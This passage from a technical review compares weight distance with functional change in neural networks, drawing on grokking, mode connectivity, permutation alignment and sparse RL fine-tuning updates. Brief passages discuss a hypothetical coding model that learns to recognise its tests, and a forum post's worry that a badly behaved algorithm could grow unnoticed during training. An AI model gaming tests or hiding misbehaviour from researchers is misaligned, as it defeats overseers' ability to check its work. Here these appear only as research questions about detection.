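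If the weights move a long way, they might still do so along a simple route. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, four of which grokked. Xu saved the attention weights, which control how the network combines information from its inputs, every 100 steps and applied PCA to their displacement from the start. A single component accounted for 68–83% of the variance. (A later passage of the same paper gives 70–94%.)

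The share of variance that one component explains does not measure how far the weights moved. If the weights in Kataria's median run had shrunk straight towards zero, one component would explain 100% of the variance, and the distance would still be 58% of the norm.

Even as a description of shape, "one-dimensional" is too strong. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's long random walk, the first component already accounts for 61% of the variance. Xu compared the runs with simulated random walks and found the shares 5 to 20 standard deviations higher, so the concentration is real. But the runs also moved considerably in other directions. Variance is a squared length, so if the main direction accounts for 83% of the variance, the typical spread in all other directions combined is √(17/83), or about 45%, of the spread along it. At 68%, it is about 69%.

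Xu's window is also wide, running from the random starting weights until held-out accuracy has stayed above 98% for three checks, so it combines the initial memorising, the plateau and the rise in accuracy. Xu's control runs, which had no weight decay, also had moderately high shares in the first component, although nearly all failed to generalise. A high share alone therefore doesn't indicate grokking.

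Xu's follow-up on two other tasks found a less consistent pattern. In the first task, the network tracked how deeply nested each bracket is in a string of brackets, with only 50 strings for training. In one run, the first component's share peaked at step 600 and then declined, long before the network generalised at step 2,900, and it eventually fell from about 87% to 52%. The movement was therefore spreading into new directions during the plateau. In the second task, the network translated commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions, and the share kept increasing through the rise and beyond it. The controls in this follow-up had shares of only 15–30%. Xu presents this as a match with the arithmetic results, but the match is not exact, because the arithmetic controls had moderately high shares.

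The training settings in the arithmetic study give another clue about distance. Under AdamW, the total weight decay is roughly the learning rate times the decay setting times the number of steps. Xu's usual runs on addition grokked after about 2,900 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, for a total of 2.9. A slower setup, with a learning rate of 0.00005, a decay setting of 0.1 and one more layer, took about 570,000 steps, for a total of 2.85.

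With nothing to oppose it, that much decay would shrink the weights to about 6% of their original size. The network kept fitting its training data, so the gradient must have been opposing the decay. Both were acting on the weights throughout the plateau of half a million steps, even though it can look like a period in which nothing happens. The slow run took smaller steps, but the total distance it travelled probably wasn't short.

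This rule is only approximate. When Xu varied only the learning rate, the total decay ranged from about 2 to about 4, while the number of steps differed by a factor of nearly 700. Kataria's networks fit the rule less well. In Kataria's fitted formula, doubling the learning rate cuts the time to generalise by about 30%, and doubling the decay setting cuts it by about 36%, whereas under the rule either change would halve it.

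Xu also tested whether training along the main directions alone was enough for grokking. After step 500, when the networks had memorised their data, Xu weakened the part of the gradient outside a 16-dimensional subspace made from the top two components of each attention matrix. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it entirely prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

This suggests that a network can't reach the generalising solution by moving only along the directions where it moves most. But this evidence is weaker than it seems. The 16 directions all lie in the attention weights, so completely confining the gradient to them stopped it from changing any weights outside attention. Confining the gradient to 16 random directions stopped grokking too.

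### Functional change during the plateau

Both the weights and the function keep changing during the plateau. In Power and colleagues' division run, held-out loss rose throughout the plateau, so the network's outputs on held-out pairs were changing.

To examine this period more closely, Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the output at earlier checkpoints came from the five frequencies their finished network relied on. They calculated a restricted loss by keeping only those five frequencies in the output scores. They also calculated an excluded loss on the training pairs by removing those five.

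The restricted and excluded losses both changed steadily while held-out accuracy was still close to chance. The restricted loss fell as the part of the output that adds the two numbers improved. The excluded loss rose as the network relied less and less on memorisation for its training answers.

Accuracy can miss this kind of change because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose memorisation gives a wrong answer to a held-out pair a score of 9 and the right answer a score of 0, while the part that does the addition steadily raises the right answer's score from 0 to 10. The network's answer stays wrong for the first nine-tenths of that change and then flips. The function moves at a constant speed when measured by the scores, but the disagreement rate between the network and its finished version doesn't change until the answer flips, and then it changes abruptly. On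 a training pair, both parts favour the right answer, so the disagreement rate stays at zero throughout.

Whether grokking is sudden therefore depends on how functional distance is measured. Nearly all the change in disagreement on held-out pairs happens during the rise in held-out accuracy, but much of the change in output scores happens earlier.

Tasks with numerical answers have a similar problem, because accuracy depends on how much error is allowed. Liu and colleagues' student–teacher experiment counted an output as correct if its error was below 0.01, so a drop in error from 0.011 to 0.009 would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

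Restricted and excluded loss have two limits as measures of distance. Researchers can compute them only if they already know the finished solution, which is possible for modular addition but currently very hard for most tasks. Both losses also measure edited versions of one network's output, not the difference between two checkpoints. Still, the five-frequency part belongs to the real output, so when it grows, the network's scores are almost certainly changing too.

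### Grokking while the weights grow

The evidence so far for a large movement rests mainly on a falling weight norm, but some networks grok while their norm rises. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden units on 90% of the 529 possible pairs for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked, and its weight norm increased during training. The same happened on a second task, learning a polynomial.

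Kumar and colleagues are among those who explain grokking as a late transition from lazy training to feature learning, which they also call the rich regime. The network first fits the training data as well as it can with its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, held-out performance stays poor until they change.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α, since a larger α makes training lazier. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. On handwritten digits, where Liu and colleagues had produced grokking by starting with a large norm, they removed the delay by changing α without changing the starting norm. They think a large starting norm causes grokking because it makes training lazy, not because generalising solutions always have small norms.

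In this account, weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime. With Nanda and colleagues' transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the grokking delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. But that transformer departed from its linear approximation early in training and grokked anyway, so the transition out of lazy training can't be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues call this transition sufficient but not necessary for grokking.

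Theorists disagree about how necessary weight decay is for grokking. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), decay triggers or speeds up the passage out of the lazy regime, and to its authors' knowledge grokking cannot occur without decay in regression, where the outputs are numbers rather than categories. But Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without decay on a polynomial regression task. Liu and colleagues also report a sharp late drop in held-out loss, without weight decay, in a network that predicted a property of molecules. The groups may disagree because they define grokking differently.

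Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task is simple enough to estimate the weight distance directly. An input x is a list of D random numbers, and the right answer is ½(β·x)², where β is a fixed direction. Only one direction in the input matters, and the network has to discover which. With N hidden units, each with its own weight vector wᵢ, the network computes

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

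The small number ε sets how strongly the units respond to squares, which the task requires. In the experiments, the team subtracted the untrained network's output, so the remaining output came entirely from weight changes during training.

In a very wide network, one way to do this exactly is to stretch each unit's weights along β by the factor √(1 + s), with s = ‖β‖²/(αε), and leave everything else alone. This raises the norm, in line with what Kumar and colleagues saw. If the starting weights have a typical size of 1, the move covers

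relative distance = (√(1 + s) − 1) / √D

When D = 100 and ‖β‖² = 100, the distance is about 90% of the starting norm if αε is 1 and about 4% if αε is 100. So at large α, a perfect solution lies very close to the start.

Yet the laziest networks did badly on held-out data. When the linear approximation holds and the loss is squared error, gradient descent ends at the weights that fit the training examples and are closest to the initial weights. With too few examples, those weights memorise the training data. Gradient descent can miss a generalising solution only 4% away because a memorising one is closer.

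This calculation is the best case for the idea that grokking takes only a small weight change. Two solutions can lie close together near the start and compute very different functions on new inputs. However, the calculation covers one artificial task, and it gives the distance to one possible solution, not to the one that training finds. Kumar and colleagues also started the network slightly closer to the solution by adding part of it to the initial weights. Even a small addition removed the early rise in held-out loss that usually came before the network generalised.

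The breakdown of held-out loss shows that the network relied early in training on a linear response to its inputs, which doesn't help fit a target made only of squares. Held-out loss rose as the function moved away from the target. From about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the hidden units began to line up with β, the linear part shrank, and the loss fell as the function moved towards the target.

### Movement that changes no answers

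Weights can also grow for a reason unrelated to generalising. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can reduce cross-entropy further just by becoming more confident. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this naïve loss minimisation. In a network of L ReLU layers without constant terms, multiplying all the weights by c > 1 is enough, because it multiplies the outputs by c^L.

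Doubling the weights of a three-layer network therefore multiplies every output score by 8. The weight distance is 100% of the original norm, but the disagreement rate is zero because the top-scoring answer stays the same on every input. The KL divergence is above zero because the probabilities change. For example, if the right answer out of 113 has a score of 5 and the others have 0, the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.57 before the doubling and almost exactly 1 after it.

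The effect is the opposite on held-out pairs. If a wrong answer scores 5 and the right one scores 0, the loss on that pair rises from 5.6 to 40. A growing norm can therefore raise held-out loss through a long plateau without changing any answers. This may be part of what happened in Power and colleagues' division run.

Prieto and colleagues found that after training accuracy reached 100%, the weight updates quickly lined up with the direction that only rescales the outputs. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the two reached 0.9.

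This growth eventually stops training. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, adds up their exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score leads the others by more than about 16, the other exponentials are too small to affect the sum. The computed loss and the gradient for the right answer are then exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues trained a network without weight decay on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, and its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed at chance.

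They then replaced the exponentials with a function that grows linearly for positive scores, and called the result StableMax. The same network now grokked without weight decay or other regularisation, and its norm increased substantially as it did. So grokking does not require the norm to fall, even in tasks where it usually does.

The weights may still have moved far. By the reverse triangle inequality, a network whose norm doubles has moved a distance of at least its starting norm. These runs show that much of this movement can leave the network's answers unchanged. In networks like these, the top-ranked answer can change only if the weight vector changes direction.

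Prieto and colleagues' other experiment supports this. They removed the part of each gradient that points along the weight vector, leaving only the part that changes the vector's direction. With very small steps, this keeps the weight norm constant. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 got every held-out answer right within 400 steps, with no initial phase of overfitting. Liu and colleagues' transformer with a fixed norm supports the same conclusion.

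The studies measured different things over different periods, so it helps to set them side by side.

| Study | Weights | Function | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, student with doubled starting norm | Norm has to fall by about half | Held-out accuracy reaches 95% | Plateau and rise |
| Liu and colleagues, transformer | Norm climbs, then falls below its starting value | Held-out answers go from nearly all wrong to nearly all right | Whole run |
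| Kataria, median run | Distance of more than 58% of the memorising norm | Held-out accuracy reaches 95% | Plateau and most of the rise |
| Xu, arithmetic | One component holds 68–83% of attention-weight variance; no distance | Held-out accuracy reaches 98% | Whole run |
| Nanda and colleagues | Not a measure of weights | Restricted loss falls and excluded loss rises | Plateau |
| Kumar and colleagues | Norm rises | Held-out loss rises, then falls | Whole run |
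| Prieto and colleagues, StableMax | Norm rises substantially | Held-out accuracy rises late | Whole run |

None of these rows gives the distance covered during the rise in held-out accuracy alone. Researchers could measure it with little compute by saving the weights at three points in a run: when training accuracy reaches 99%, when held-out accuracy first leaves chance, and when it reaches 95%. For each pair of checkpoints, they could compute the weight distance, cosine similarity and path length, plus the disagreement and KL divergence on training and held-out inputs. Hidden units keep the same order within a single run, so reordering wouldn't affect the comparison.

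The cosine between the memorising and generalising weights would be the most informative number. If it stayed close to 1, a narrow version of the original idea would still hold, in which the weights travel a long way, mostly in a direction that changes no answers, and a slight turn produces the new answers. The same measurements on a run that never generalises would show how much of the movement comes from continued training alone.

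## When different weights compute the same function

In grokking, the weights move far and the network's answers change. But two networks can also be far apart in weight space and give the same answers, as separately trained networks often do. Benjamin and colleagues' three runs had little in common in their weights, yet they followed nearly the same early path in function space. A large weight distance can therefore mean either that training reached a different solution or that it reached the same solution with the weights arranged differently. Researchers have several ways to tell these cases apart, but each has limitations.

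### Grokked and steadily trained networks

A network can learn modular addition by grokking, or by ordinary training in which training and held-out accuracy improve together. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the two routes lead to the same kind of network. They kept the data, design and regularisation the same and varied only the constant by which they multiplied the starting weights. Large constants produced grokking and small ones produced steady learning. They counted a run as grokking if the network took longer to generalise after fitting the training data than it had taken to fit that data.

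One of their tasks used the Ising model from physics, a simplified magnet made of a grid of spins that each point up or down. At low temperatures the spins tend to line up, and at high temperatures they point at random. The networks had to classify 16 × 16 grids as ordered or disordered. The grid's energy, which goes up with every pair of neighbouring spins that point in opposite directions, is a good guide to the right class. In both the grokked and the steadily trained networks, the units in the final layer tracked the energy almost perfectly. Three of the grokked runs were partial exceptions, with units that tracked the surplus of up spins over down spins instead.

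The other task was addition modulo 113, which networks can solve with sines and cosines. To check whether both kinds of network did so, the team rewrote each hidden unit's weights as a mixture of waves and computed the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ W⁴ / (Σ W²)²

Each W is the strength of one wave in the mixture. The ratio is 1 if the unit uses a single wave, ½ if it splits its weight equally between the sine and cosine of one frequency, and below 0.01 if it spreads it evenly over all the waves. The ratio averaged 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained ones, so both had learned much the same features. All the runs reached 100% accuracy, so the disagreement rate between any two of them was zero.

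The networks differed in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues pruned each network by setting the smallest weights in every layer to zero, and averaged its held-out accuracy over all levels of pruning. With a as that average, they defined compressibility as

c = 1 / (1 − a)

A network that kept perfect accuracy until it had lost 95% of its weights, and then got everything wrong, would score 20, while one that failed the same way after losing half its weights would score 2. On modular addition, all the grokked networks were about equally compressible, while the steadily trained ones became more compressible as their starting weights got smaller. With ten times the usual weight decay and small starting weights, a network could lose 95% of its weights and only 5% of its accuracy.

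This difference disappeared when the team raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and the Ising networks showed no such pattern. In the most compressible networks, the inverse participation ratio had fallen almost tenfold, which means they had nearly lost their sine and cosine features. They are therefore poor evidence that networks can store the same features more efficiently. Even the milder compression came with weaker sine and cosine features.

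*Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract from the same project, adds a third task, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. It reports that the features were the same on all three tasks and that the efficiency of the encodings differed by up to a factor of ten. The full paper covers only the Ising model and modular addition, so less detail is available about the digit result.

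Manning-Coe and colleagues did not measure the weight distance between grokked and steadily trained networks, but their pruning results show that the weights differ by more than a reordering of the hidden units. Pruning deletes the smallest weights in a layer wherever they are, so reordering the units would not change how compressible a network is.

### The straight line between two networks

Researchers can also compare two trained networks by testing the networks that lie between them. Linear interpolation mixes the two sets of weights:

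θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₁ + α θ₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one network to the other, and at ½ it is their plain average. If the error stays low all the way, the two networks are linearly mode connected. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the error barrier, where E is the error rate:

barrier = max over α of E(θ(α)) − ½ [E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)]

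They treated a barrier below 2% as no barrier, to allow for noise.

In the experiment that poses a problem for Wentworth's theory, copies of one network train on differently ordered data. When the copies were made at initialisation, the error along the line between their weights rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. This barrier vanished when the copies were made after 3% of training for ResNet-20, 1.5% for VGG-16 and 20% for ResNet-50, all image-recognition networks.

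Copies without a barrier between them were still far apart, even though every network on the line between them reached full test accuracy. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between the finished copies was more than half the distance the network travels in its whole training run. For Inception-v3 it was about half, and for ResNet-50 about a quarter. This distance fell smoothly the later the copies separated, so it did not show where the barrier disappeared.

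The absence of a barrier doesn't show that two networks give more similar answers, either. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that the two copies classified differently, and for the full networks the count was about the same with or without a barrier. For heavily pruned versions of ResNet-20, it fell from about 1,100 images in 10,000 to about 350 as the barrier disappeared. Part of that fall came from better accuracy, which lowers the maximum possible disagreement. But disagreement also fell as a share of that maximum, from 50% to 21%, so the pruned networks did give more similar answers.

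A barrier is no proof of a difference. Take a network with two hidden units and a single input:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

With weights (1, −1), the network computes the absolute value of x, because one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. With weights (−1, 1), it computes the same function. The distance between the two settings is √8, or about 2.83, which is twice the weight norm of either. Halfway between them, the weights are (0, 0) and the network outputs zero for every input. The error at this midpoint is the height of the barrier between the two settings.

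### Matching the hidden units

Swapping the two units in that example removes both the distance and the barrier. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that a suitable reordering of the hidden units would likewise remove the barrier between most solutions found by gradient descent. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa developed ways to find such a reordering. Trying every reordering is infeasible, since ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 of them.

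One of their methods runs both networks on the same data and pairs up the units that respond most alike. Another ignores the data and looks for the reordering π that brings the weights closest together:

minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖ over all reorderings π

The minimum distance is a fairer measure than the raw one because it ignores differences in unit order. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable for all but the shallowest networks. Ainsworth and colleagues improve one layer's order at a time, holding the others fixed, until no change reduces the distance. This takes from seconds to a few minutes. A third, much slower method uses training to search for the order that minimizes the loss of the averaged network.

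With these methods, the team connected two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, which they believe nobody had done before. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it.

Ainsworth and colleagues found evidence that reordering cannot connect every pair of good networks. In small networks, matching left high barriers early in training, and these went away only gradually as training continued. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering connects. Gradient descent did not find these solutions, so the example doesn't refute the conjecture. It does suggest that connectivity depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and not on the network's design alone.

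*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that matching lowers the barrier at every width, but that in sufficiently wide networks the barrier is nearly zero even without it. Matching can also fail, even between networks that started from identical weights and then diverged. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that matching such networks by weights did not reduce the barriers between them. For two transformers, an image model and the language model BERT, matching found no reordering better than leaving every unit where it was.

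Transformers have symmetries beyond the reordering of units. An attention layer depends on certain pairs of weight matrices only through their product, so any invertible change to one can be undone in the other. Skip connections carry a running total of signals through the network, and rotating that total everywhere also preserves the function if the weights that read and write it change to match. The rotation symmetry holds for a common form of normalisation, and a small rewriting extends it to another. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found that reordering alone often left barriers between transformers. They combined one rotation for the whole network with reordering the units and matching the attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) in each layer. This gave straight paths with a low barrier, or none, between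 separately trained image transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 language models.

If two networks can be aligned using known symmetries, that is good evidence that they had only seemed to be in unrelated places. Failure to align them is harder to interpret, because the list of symmetries may be incomplete. Before 2025, anyone who relied on reordering units alone might have concluded that two GPT-2 models had found different solutions.

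Some networks can keep moving for ever while their function settles down. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, describe pairs of hidden units whose incoming weights become equal while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. A simple pair of this kind computes

f(x) = [tanh((w + ε)x) − tanh((w − ε)x)] / 2ε

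where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. As ε shrinks, the function approaches x·tanh′(wx), which is the rate at which tanh(wx) changes with w. Going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 moves the outgoing weights from ±50 to ±500, a weight distance of about 636. For inputs between −1 and 1, the output changes by less than 0.0001.

Martinelli and colleagues found that gradient descent often enters such channels when it trains small networks to predict numbers. The loss falls extremely slowly in these channels, which look like ordinary flat minima unless inspected carefully. For these networks, the final weight distance depends mainly on when the researcher stops training.

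### The Clock and the Pizza

Functional distance also misses some differences between networks, because two networks can agree on every input and still work differently inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that they learned at least two procedures. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, adds the two numbers' angles. The Pizza instead uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

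A clock face shows why the midpoint is enough to identify the sum. The pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The lines cut the face into slices, hence the name. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints all fall on the centre.

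For a single frequency w, the scores the two procedures give to a candidate answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With w = 2π/59, the factor is 1 when a and b are equal and about 0.03 when they differ by 29. In the latter case, the right answer still scores highest in exact arithmetic, but by so little that small errors can make a wrong answer score higher. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another.

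Zhong and colleagues tested this on two transformers. One had its attention fixed at a constant and used the Pizza, and the other had standard attention and used the Clock. With one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. When they kept only three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to 91.4%, while the Clock network's stayed at 100%. As they turned the attention up from constant to standard, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. Only about a third of their one-layer networks with perfect held-out accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them in other ways, such as lines or three-dimensional curves, which the team left mostly unexplained.

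If a Clock network and a Pizza network both answer all 3,481 possible pairs correctly, their disagreement rate on those pairs is zero. But their scores differ, so KL divergence could distinguish them.

In other cases, no measure of outputs can distinguish two networks that compute the same function differently. For example, the absolute value of x equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2·ReLU(x) − x. Two networks that compute it in these different ways would have different internal signals but identical outputs on every input. They would react differently to pruning, and probably to further training.

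Researchers now dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained circuits, treating all the units that serve one representation as a single geometric object instead of examining them one by one. They conclude that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention use equivalent representations and the same algorithm.

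*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar view in a different way. The Chinese Remainder Theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11. According to the paper, both kinds of network use an approximate version of this method. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct one.

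The differences in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured remain despite these results. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the level of detail at which two procedures count as the same. A researcher who asks whether training found "the same solution" also has to choose that level, and neither weight distance nor functional distance determines which level to use.

### Loss basins and algorithms

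*Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, a forum post, argues that the valleys, or basins, seen in the loss landscape don't each belong to one algorithm. Many people assume they do, and picture a grokking network staying in the memorising valley until it stumbles into the generalising one. The post's evidence comes from Nanda and colleagues' work, in which the circuits for modular addition began to form near the start of training, while memorisation still determined nearly all the answers. The network was building two algorithms at once while it appeared to be going down one valley. The valley that researchers can see belongs to whichever algorithm currently affects the loss most.

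The post includes a worrying speculation about AI safety. Shaping training so that a well-behaved algorithm has by far the largest basin might not keep the network there. If a badly behaved algorithm would do better on the training objective, it might develop slowly in the background, where researchers could mistake it for noise. The post leaves open whether the result carries over to large language models, which have far less spare capacity relative to their data.

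The most serious objection in the comments concerns the word "basin". The commenter argues that, strictly, a basin contains only weights that the network's internal symmetries can turn into one another, so all its points share the same intermediate computations as well as the same outputs. On this definition, every new piece of circuitry takes the network into another basin, and a grokking network passes through dozens of them. It can't be in two at once, so a network that half memorises and half adds is running a third algorithm, which has its own basin.

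If "basin" has that meaning, the objection is correct, and the post's title is false by definition. But a plot of training loss doesn't show strict basins. All networks with near-zero training loss look alike on it, whichever algorithm they run, as the commenter's own description of a connected low-loss region made up of many basins implies. The post's practical warning therefore still holds, as long as "visible" stays in the title.

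The evidence for gradual building is also narrower than the post suggests. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' Ising networks, the units' correlation with energy stayed roughly flat throughout the plateau before generalisation. The weights were mostly shrinking towards zero, and the team found no sign that a hidden algorithm was forming. On modular addition, they did see the features improve during the plateau. Whether a second algorithm develops unseen seems to depend on the task.

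Another commenter pointed to research by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues that ties linear connectivity to the mechanisms networks use. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) summarises it as a proof that two models which cannot be linearly connected are mechanistically dissimilar, but the commenter calls this a conjecture. Either way, the claim must allow for symmetries, or the two copies of the absolute-value network would count as different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues also found curved low-loss paths between networks with dissimilar mechanisms, but no straight ones, even after reordering neurons. A low-loss path is therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm unless it is straight.

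### When a large distance is evidence

Anyone who infers a different solution from a large weight distance needs a baseline for comparison. Frankle and colleagues' results provide one for image networks. Changing only the random order of the data put two copies about half as far apart as the distance covered in training, with no barrier between them. Suppose two coding models start from the same weights, and one learns to write honest programs while the other learns to recognise its tests. If they are no farther apart than two honest models trained on differently shuffled data, the distance is no evidence that either found a loophole. Even a larger distance might come from unit order, rescaling, or a pair of units whose outgoing weights are still growing.

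A large weight distance can't refute the claim that training finds only nearby solutions if "nearby" refers to behaviour. To test it, a researcher would have to match the networks' units, then compare outputs on inputs where the suspected loophole would show. If the outputs agree there too, only examining the internal computation could still reveal a difference, and that is far harder for models much larger than those that do modular addition.

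## Weight movement and functional change in fine-tuning

Fine-tuned weights are easier to compare because every run starts from the same pretrained network. The hidden units usually stay in the same order, so a large distance is less likely to come from rearranged units. Distances also tend to be small. Researchers noticed this before today's chat models existed, and later work has mostly asked how much such small movements can change behaviour.

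### Early measurements

Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, fine-tuned a version of BERT with 109 million weights on eight GLUE tasks. Training took between 234 and 36,816 steps, depending on the task. For the matrices in BERT's attention layers they measured L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes instead of their squares. Fine-tuning had moved these matrices by between 0.1 and 3.3, while two random initialisations lay 17 to 20 apart. (The figures fit the largest column total in a 768 × 768 matrix. The total over all the entries would be about 14,000 for two random starts.)

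The matrices had barely turned either. The angle between a matrix before and after fine-tuning was between about 0.2 and 5 degrees, whereas two unrelated random matrices are almost exactly at right angles. If a matrix keeps its length, a turn of 5 degrees is a relative distance of about 9%. Random starts are a weak baseline, and the distance grew with the number of training steps, so the matrices stayed close partly because fine-tuning was short.

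In the same paper, Radiya-Dixit and Wang also found good solutions further away. They adapted BERT to each task by setting some pretrained weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. Zeroing anywhere from 1% to 40% of the weights reduced performance only slightly, although most of these solutions were far from the pretrained weights in L1 distance. Ordinary fine-tuning ended nearby because of where it started and how it moved, not because the distant solutions were bad.

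For image networks, *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay in the same low-loss basin and close together in L2 distance. Averaging their weights doesn't harm performance.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) finds that fine-tuned language models tend to end up in one of a few loss basins, instead of all sharing a single one. On tests of paraphrase, grammar and whether one sentence follows from another, models joined by a low-loss straight line in weight space tended to handle unfamiliar inputs in the same way. Matching the models' hidden units did not merge the basins. Models can therefore start from the same weights, learn the same task and still behave differently on inputs unlike their training data.

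*SPDF* (2023) reports that the weight vectors of larger pretrained models turn through a smaller angle during fine-tuning. The angle measures movement relative to the size of the weight vector, so the total distance may not shrink as models grow. The same is true of wider networks trained from scratch.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

In 2025, researchers turned from measuring how far weights move to counting how many move. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al.) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

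The changed weights were scattered through nearly all the matrices, and the changes had almost full rank, whereas LoRA allows only low-rank changes. In two further experiments, the team repeated a training run with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The restricted models scored slightly higher than the originals on average, 41.9% against 40.3% in one experiment and 72.2% against 69.8% in the other. Leaving the other weights trainable evidently contributed little, although the team needed a full run to identify which weights to train.

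"Reinforcement learning" is a broad label here. It includes DPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of paired responses, one better than the other, and never samples from the model during training. When Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the cause of the sparsity, the source of the training data mattered more than the method:

| Training method | Data close to the model's own outputs? | Weights unchanged |
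|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91% |
| The same, repeated with fresh answers | Yes | 69% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | No | 7% |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning on similar data | Yes | 81% |
| DPO without that step | No | 7–8% |

A model needs only small changes to train on text it was already likely to write. A KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, had almost no effect on the share of weights left unchanged, which was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. These comparisons mix published models with different training settings, so they don't completely isolate the effect of the training data.

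Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, gives two incompatible estimates for supervised fine-tuning. Balashov reports in a figure caption that it left about 5–15% of the weights unchanged, but writes in the main text that only about 10% changed, which would make supervised fine-tuning sparser than reinforcement learning. The caption agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' results, and the main text probably swaps "changed" and "unchanged". The preprint adds little independent support because it covers the same algorithms and many of the same models as Mukherjee and colleagues' work and reports nearly the same numbers.

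### How much of the sparsity is rounding

These counts compare weights stored in bf16, so some "unchanged" weights may have moved by amounts too small to survive rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues also ignore changes within a tolerance of 0.00001, and their appendix repeats the count with a tolerance a thousand times smaller. The unchanged share then drops from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model based on Mistral 7B and from 91.4% to 62.6% for another, but stays at 68% for DeepSeek's maths model. The stricter count still shows a contrast with supervised fine-tuning, but it lowers many of the high figures.

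In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the rounding objection by repeating their training in fp32. The sparsity disappeared, and the models performed identically. The small learning rates that produce the sparsity are hard to avoid, because rates above about 0.000005 destabilised training in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments.

Zhu and colleagues argue that more than rounding is involved. To support this, they compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, 55–60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance.

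That chance figure assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights more likely to change because they need a smaller update to reach the next bf16 value. All five runs began with the same small weights, so some of the overlap would appear even if training pushed equally hard on every weight. Zhu and colleagues also rotated parts of the network without changing its function, and the overlap disappeared. But a rotation changes which weights are small, so this test doesn't show whether the overlap came from training or from rounding either. Comparing the fp32 copies of the five finished models would be a cleaner test.

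### Functional effects of changes too small to save

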